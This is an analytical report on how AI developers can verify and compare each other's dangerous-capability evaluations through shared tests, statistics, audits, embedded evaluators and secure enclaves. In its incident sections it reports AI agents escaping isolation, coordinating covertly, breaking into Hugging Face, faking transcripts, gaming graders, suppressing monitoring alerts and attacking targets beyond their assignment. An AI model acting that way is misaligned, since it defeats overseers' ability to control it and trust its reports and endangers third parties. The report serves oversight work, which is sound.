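Many of these problems become smaller when one organisation runs the same test on several companies' models, because it can keep the tasks, budgets and scoring rules the same. AISI did this with The Last Ones in May 2026, when the newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI could learn more from those two results than from each other's system cards, because neither company chose the network or graded the attempts.

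The tester still has to choose which skills to measure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks, which test narrower skills. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in April, which would have put it slightly ahead. These differences are too small to justify ranking one model above the other. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded more cautiously that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview.

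A consistent difference across several tests is more convincing. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on tests involving real systems, Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges (14% for Sol), 30% on Medium (15% for Sol) and 39% on Hard (17% for Sol). Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, rated Elite. On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

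Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model will fail. A developer whose model failed many Easy challenges can't assume that it would also fail the Hard ones.

A shared test can compare only models that have been run on it. When AISI announced its Zero Energy results on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had published results only for OpenAI models. It expects to test models from other companies. Until it does, Anthropic can't use Zero Energy to tell whether its own models are ahead of or behind Astra.

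### How much ten runs can establish

The difference between Mythos Preview's 6 successes and GPT-5.5's 3 could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check. It assumes that the two models are equally good and that chance decided which 9 of the 20 runs succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 9 successes over 20 runs, and in 62,120 of them one model gets at least 6. The probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, is therefore about 0.37.

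Researchers usually want that probability to be below 0.05 before they call one model better. The result also doesn't prove that the two are equal. With ten runs of each model, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%, and GPT-5.5's from about 7% to 65%. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is also a problem for the EU's reference-model rules, which allow only a negligible margin of error when a developer compares scores.

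AISI also counts the steps each model completes, which gives more information from a small number of runs than the pass rate alone. A pass rate counts a run that fails at step 31 the same as one that fails at step 3. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A few runs are enough to distinguish two models when the difference is extreme. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol had made only four attempts, the probability of such a split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra by chance would be about 0.0005 under Fisher's test.

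A misconfigured router gave the Astra models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so their perfect record doesn't show that they could have entered from outside. More runs with the same fault would not show it either.

Results with zero successes need particular care, because developers use them to argue that a model is safe. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *r*, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − *r*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A model with that success rate would fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only higher rates.

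An attacker may be able to try many times. At a success rate of 9.5%, 20 independent attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 attempts with no successes. These would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. A frontier developer can afford this for its most important tests. If a competitor reports only "no successes", the first question is how many attempts it made.

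### Why "High" does not translate

Companies also assign their models to risk levels. These levels have similar purposes, but the companies define them differently, so a competitor's level may not be a good substitute for the scores behind it. The table compares the main biological thresholds in OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an earlier edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from May 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. OpenAI's wording comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

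| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic: "CBRN-3" | Google DeepMind: "CBRN uplift 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help must achieve | Creation of known biological or chemical threats | Creation or acquisition of weapons, and their use | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

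A model might help a novice make a small amount of a known toxin but give no useful advice on spreading it. It could reach OpenAI's High threshold but fall below Anthropic's, which includes using the weapon, and below Google DeepMind's if the expected harm is small. Another model might be useless to novices but greatly help a small group with some money and a trained biologist. It could reach Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

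OpenAI also compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore count as High even if it adds little to what people can get from other AI models. A company that used today's tools as its baseline might place the same model lower.

The cyber thresholds differ even more. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High threshold is to automate a whole attack. A model met Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, which it could do by assisting skilled people without automating anything. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but set no threshold that would trigger particular safeguards. At that time, a competitor could learn nothing about an Anthropic model's hacking ability from the fact that it had crossed no cyber threshold.

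Companies also require different amounts of evidence before they assign a level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It was similarly cautious with Astra in August 2026, before it had confirmed that the model was at Critical. A company that waits for firm proof would give an identical model a lower level. A developer reading "treated as High" needs to know whether the competitor showed that the model has the ability or only failed to rule it out.

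A conversion table cannot put two developers' results on one scale while their thresholds are vaguely defined. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% on how well it defined the risk it was willing to accept.

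The tests behind a capability level are more useful than the level's name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. Google could test Gemini with the evaluations it can obtain, then judge the results against its own definition of a dangerous ability.

OpenAI has since proposed common capability limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the main measure alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, so it needs no harness and gives a model no task to cheat on. But values aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into different units. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't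 capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

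## Confirming a result one did not produce

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where the older GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Suppose Google wants to know how much to trust this result before deciding how closely to monitor its own models. It could rerun the test on the version of Astra that OpenAI sells. It could look for results from a government institute, which may get access to a model before release, or for an assessment by outsiders OpenAI let into the company. Each of these can usually establish more than the one before. Google could also ask for technical proof that OpenAI ran the stated test on the stated model, but that would leave most other questions open.

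The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments separates two ways of confirming a result, checking the developer's work and testing the same claim by other methods. The Forum calls the second a robustness assessment. An assessor can check the work by repeating the tests, reviewing whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Developers also hire outsiders to supply skills or staff they lack, which the Forum calls supplementation. These outsiders help produce the result, so a competitor shouldn't count their involvement as confirmation.

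In OpenAI's test, Astra never left its target, but in AISI's test with simulated open-source projects, it sometimes attacked projects outside its assignment. Both results can be correct, so it matters whether a competitor repeats the original test or runs a different one. If Google repeated OpenAI's test exactly, it might confirm OpenAI's figure but miss the behaviour that AISI found.

### Rerunning a test through the public API

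To repeat OpenAI's test, Google would need the exact prompts, scoring rules and settings, and access to the same version of Astra. It would run the tasks, score the answers by OpenAI's rules, and score a sample by hand to see whether the rules make sense. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually rerun only the results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can reveal mistakes in the original software, a biased scoring method, or a model that behaves differently after a trivial change to the prompt.

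Rerunning OpenAI's tests is the cheapest method. Google would pay for staff time and API use, which might come to a few hundred dollars for short questions and tens of thousands for long hacking tasks. It would not need OpenAI's help if the test materials were public, but developers often withhold them because they are dangerous or because publication would spoil the test. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Google should expect similar success rates rather than identical answers.

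The public version includes its safeguards, so a rerun can confirm only that the product now on sale behaves roughly as OpenAI reported on these tasks. If the results differ, Google should check for different settings before suspecting dishonesty.

### Testing by a government institute

A government institute can test a model before its public release, and can draw on experts that companies can't easily hire. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early example from December 2024. The American and British institutes received early access to o1 and separately tested its abilities in hacking, biology and software development. They asked it questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, and had scientists probe it by hand. They also tested older models from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison, and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Specialists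 from the National Security Agency and other agencies helped the American institute.

The institutes got different results on whether o1 was better at hacking than the older models. It solved 45% of the American institute's 40 challenges, against 35% for the best older model. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, it solved 36%, against 46% for the best older model. The institutes used different tasks, and NIST warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. A competitor that read only one set of results could have misjudged whether o1 was better or worse than the older models.

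The version of o1 that the institutes tested also had trouble using tools. The institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and made no claims about any other version. A competitor could therefore conclude that o1 had at least the abilities it showed, but not that the released model would fail where the tested version did.

Safeguards often change even later than the model does. AISI found a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI cited its own campaigns with outside testers as evidence that it worked. A competitor that knew only that "AISI tested GPT-5.5" would probably have assumed that AISI had confirmed both the problem and the fix,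 when it had confirmed only the problem.

In August 2026 the US government met the leading AI companies at the White House and settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The government kept the text private, which smaller developers resented (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A developer outside the arrangement can't tell what a competitor's model had to do to get through the review.

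Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the framework exempts open-weight models and encourages companies to share a model only when it is nearly ready for release. Once they share it, their own employees can no longer use it. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that this could push companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally. A late review covers something close to the final product, but it leaves months of internal use unexamined.

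Government testing costs a competitor nothing, and the institutes that do it have no product to sell. Their published results are the best evidence most competitors will get about a model's dangerous abilities. The results are much weaker evidence about how the developer runs its business, because an institute that receives a model for a few weeks doesn't see the company's other models, its security or its decisions.

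### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders examine the whole company, using confidential information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which express how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
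|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and practice that differs from the documents |
| 2: moderate | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, and hidden training runs |
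| 3: high | Full access to every model and the right to examine anything, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks with tamper-evident records, hardware verification and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

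When Brundage and colleagues published the framework in January 2026, auditors could already work at level 1. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and the higher levels to be possible in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. From such an audit, Google could learn that outsiders spent three weeks looking for a dangerous ability in Astra and did not find it. At level 2, the auditor might report that it reproduced a sample of OpenAI's tests and confirmed that OpenAI followed its own release procedure. A company that wants to rely on a competitor's internal tests needs at least a level 2 audit, because otherwise it cannot know whether the competitor published only its best results.

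An audit can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may examine the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company, or the company may change the model's tools or filters after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change.

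In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with roughly level 1 access. OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without its usual restraints, the model's private reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to questions about its safety practices. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Only about 5% of the agents involved (running copies of a model, each working on its own task) were copies of Sol. Nearly all the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so even a flawless evaluation of Sol would have covered very little of the danger.

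### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After the break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail, so readers can see which parts of the story outsiders confirmed.

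OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine on 29 July. They concerned the models and instructions involved, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents concealed their actions or worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI proposed the question about the test and set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help.

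The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits, so even a short investigation like this one is expensive.

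OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they may not have shown how the agents usually behaved. After the investigators raised this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

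Other assessors could copy this check to test whether a developer has handed over a fair selection of its records. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the check could have missed events that someone had removed from both.

The investigation independently described the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. The investigators also found that agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, always in small experiments. This matters to anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

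OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but the two reports do not independently confirm each other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also drew on the investigators' work when writing its report.

OpenAI's report covered an important subject that the outside investigators had agreed to leave alone, which was where the behaviour came from. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. The outside investigation can't confirm this explanation, but a competitor can still treat it as a warning and look for similar cheating in its own training runs. Before relying on OpenAI's remedy, the competitor would need an outsider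 to examine the training records.

Another weakness was that the investigators couldn't read all the text and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often sided with the agents they were reviewing. In one case, the reviewing model did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description. Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

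OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, though the investigators had described most of the gaps themselves.

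On 28 July, the day before the seven questions were settled, METR called for investigations that also trace the causes of such behaviour and check whether the planned remedies address them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a successful inquiry of the narrower kind.

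### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period, with access closer to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how the company uses and monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn through an API.

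Apollo has some experimental evidence that it helps to test earlier versions of a model. It tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run, after giving them further training for the experiment. In one scenario, according to MINT Research, an earlier version chose what the automated grader would reward over what the developer wanted in 40% of cases, and a late version did so in 87%. A tester with only the last version could not have seen this change. Apollo proposes that outsiders examine these intermediate versions, then the training data, and then the developer's response to each warning sign. They can do this during training, so it need not delay a release.

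Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. Anthropic soon announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI's successor SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. One is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The choice matters because an evaluator might spend a week testing one model, while an auditor in Brundage and colleagues' sense would examine the company. A competitor told that a company has complied with this clause should still ask which kind of assessor it used and what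 the assessor could see.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
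| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

According to ITPro, besides source code and training data, the assessors can get intermediate versions of models and talk with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. This is far more access than a customer or competitor gets. Goodfire's work is partly supplementation in the Forum's sense, because it will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training. That may make the models safer without doing much to help a competitor judge whether OpenAI's claims are true.

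Apollo's agreement is the most useful to a competitor, because its terms help in interpreting the eventual reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish something learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A competitor should therefore read any redactions and refusals as carefully as the findings.

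Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Mother Jones makes a similar criticism, noting that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo speaks to. METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of how it is meeting its commitments under the Accord, which is worded more loosely than Altman's pledge.

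None of the reports had been published when OpenAI announced the agreements. If Apollo started that day, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Until an assessor publishes, a competitor knows only that OpenAI has agreed to be assessed, which is a good sign about its openness but no evidence about its models. METR has meanwhile continued its separate evaluations of individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one of Claude Opus 5.5, carried out with Anthropic's cooperation and dated 22 September.

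### Money, time and immature tests

Critics object that an assessor chosen by the developer is not truly independent. Accenture, for instance, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Nonprofits have subtler ties. METR takes no fee, but has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

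Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on system safety, replied that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That is a good reason to accept some personal ties if the assessor discloses them, but it doesn't address financial ties. Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, has suggested paying for audits from a common industry fund, or letting companies pay for an auditor that someone else selects. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits from several of them.

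Preventing developers from choosing their own assessors would probably help more than banning fees. METR received no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it depended on OpenAI for access and for any future invitation. An assessor that the developer can't replace has less reason to soften a report.

Outside assessors often get less time than they want. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed these limits, so a competitor can give less weight to a reassuring result from those four days. Longer embedded assessments partly address the shortage of time, but they don't replace specialist tests of the final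 model, which still have to fit into the days before launch.

The tests themselves are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem is worse when researchers evaluate several interacting agents. An assessor can reproduce a result exactly even when the test is badly designed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reviewing a test's design as well as its results, for instance to check whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

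Weak tests can still be better evidence than anything else available, as Conrad Stosz of Transluce argues. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. That conclusion is modest but useful. Because it covers only current models, a competitor should be more cautious about the next generation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks assessors have too little bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and set their extent. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission annual independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. These audits check compliance, so a summary might confirm that a company followed its procedures without confirming any particular test result.

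Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. It would have no government oversight, so the companies being assessed could end up writing the rules for their assessors.

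### Proving which test ran on which model

An assessor normally has to trust the developer to run the right model, and the developer often has to trust the assessor with secrets. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, reduces the need for this trust by keeping data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software it has loaded, which lets each side check that the agreed program is running.

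In the summer of 2026, AVERI used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from a safety benchmark. MINT Research describes the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

1. Google submitted the code for running its model, and AVERI submitted the code for its test. Each could hide sensitive sections from the other. The design allowed hidden sections to use only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data over the network.
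2. Both sides approved the code, using the attestation to confirm that the enclave had loaded it.
3. Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted prompts entered the enclave, where the model answered the prompts.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test the same way with its own prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for the trial and the later tests. The trial ran GPT-2, by then a very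 old and small model, on five sample questions, and the secure computation took just over a minute.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a lightweight commercial model. It ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the largest models need many processors working together. The pilot's technical report puts the added computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of the H100 rather than from the pilot itself. Most of the expense lay in legal agreements and code review. The method's developers want to extend it to groups of encrypted processors next, so a test of a model as large as Astra may not be far off, but it is not yet clear that it would be as cheap.

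The proof also had gaps. Rewriting all of Google's code to fit the rules was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system inside the enclave. A competitor that suspected Google of substituting another model would still have to trust Google for part of the evidence. If Google were willing to send its encrypted weights to another company's cloud, the enclave could run there, and Google would no longer sign and verify the attestation.

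Even a perfect attestation would show only that certain code ran on certain weights, not that customers use those weights. To check this, an auditor could compare the statistical patterns in the tested model's answers with those in the public model's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, propose a more direct solution, in which the customer's own connection carries proof that the model behind it passed the audit. The competitor would also have to judge whether the test was any good, which it could not do from AVERI's pilot because nobody published Gemini's score.

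Enclaves may be most useful when competitors test each other's models. OpenAI could keep its private prompts out of Google's logs and reuse them on the next Gemini model. Google could keep its weights private and prove to OpenAI which model it had supplied, instead of only promising.

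## How much weight to give a favourable report or a release

After an outsider confirms that a competitor ran a test as described, a reader still has to decide how much a good result should change their estimate of the danger. That depends on how often a dangerous model would pass the same test and whether the competitor would have published a failure.

### What a developer gains by each kind of report

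A developer that reports a dangerous ability in its model has to build and justify stronger safeguards, and strict filters may drive away customers. A high score in programming or mathematics attracts customers and requires no new safeguards.

A developer benefits from high scores on capability benchmarks and low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, so it has a reason to work harder on the benchmarks. It might give a model its best harness and many attempts on a coding benchmark, but a plain harness and a single attempt on a test of weapons knowledge. Both scores would be accurate, and the model would look both highly capable and harmless. A reader can sometimes detect this by comparing how much effort the system card reports for each kind of test.

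Developers' incentives to report dangerous abilities vary by subject. Hacking ability is dangerous, but companies that defend computer systems will pay for it, so a developer can advertise it while restricting who may use it. Dramatic claims about a model's hacking ability therefore deserve a little scepticism too. Drug companies want a model that is good at laboratory work, but no legitimate customer wants help with a biological weapon. A developer gains least by admitting that ability, so a low score on it deserves the most doubt when the report doesn't explain how testers tried to elicit it.

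A motive to understate a danger doesn't prove that anyone understated it. Staff may care more about safety than about sales, and a false claim can lead to a lawsuit. Developers also sometimes report against their own interests, as OpenAI did with its precautionary warning about Astra in August. Such a report deserves more weight than one that supports a launch.

### What silence means

In theory, a company can't hide a bad result by leaving it out. In 1981, the economist Sanford Grossman made this argument, and so did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

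Imagine that five developers have all run the same test, and everybody knows they have. The test rates each model's danger from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), and each developer got a different rating. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume the average, 3, for each model. The developers with a 1 and a 2 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. The average for the remaining three is now 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. The one with a 4 then publishes to avoid a shared average of 4.5. Only the most dangerous model is left, and readers can infer its rating of 5 even though its developer hasn't published.

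Milgrom describes a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer does best to assume the missing facts are very bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Frontier developers often don't meet these conditions. Outsiders may not know which tests a developer ran, or be able to tell whether a silent developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed why managers may withhold information even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, they can't treat silence as an admission.

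A developer also has several audiences. Customers may welcome a high hacking score that alarms regulators. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that saying nothing can be the safest choice when a company doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. They also mention research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did, to stand out from those below them. So even a company with excellent results may stay silent.

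When a test result is missing, a reader can check whether the competitor had promised to publish it. If the competitor committed to reporting that test for every model and the latest system card omits it, the reader should suspect a bad result and ask for it. The omission means much less if the competitor has never mentioned the test.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of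 earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replies in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, and to its stronger safeguards.

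Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is OpenAI's own count of lost control, and doesn't mean that its models carried out 80 attacks.

The state's claim that OpenAI's promises about safety are deceptive is the most relevant one to a competitor. If the state proves that OpenAI described its tests as closely supervised when they weren't, readers should put less trust in its other descriptions of test conditions, which outsiders can rarely check. They would have less reason to doubt scores that somebody else has reproduced. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance. A finding to that effect would show that OpenAI endangered people,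 but not that any published score was wrong.

The suit could also affect what developers choose to report. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI, including the count of incidents and an October disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count incidents. California could reasonably answer that companies will test more carefully if careless tests are expensive. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation the state proves.

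OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Some delay is reasonable, because a company needs time to investigate and warn the victims. But a competitor reading a reassuring system card can't assume that the developer has already disclosed everything that went wrong recently.

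### A Bayesian estimate

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a favourable report should change their estimate. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the reader starts with a 0.70 probability that a competitor's model lacks some dangerous ability. A model without the ability passes the competitor's test 95% of the time, but a model with it also passes 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out its full capabilities.

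The competitor runs the test once, having promised to publish the result either way, and the model passes. The probability that the model is harmless is then

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.755 ≈ 0.88.

With these inputs, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. The pass reduced the probability of danger from 30% to about 12%. A failure would have raised it to about 86%, because harmless models seldom fail this test while dangerous ones often do.

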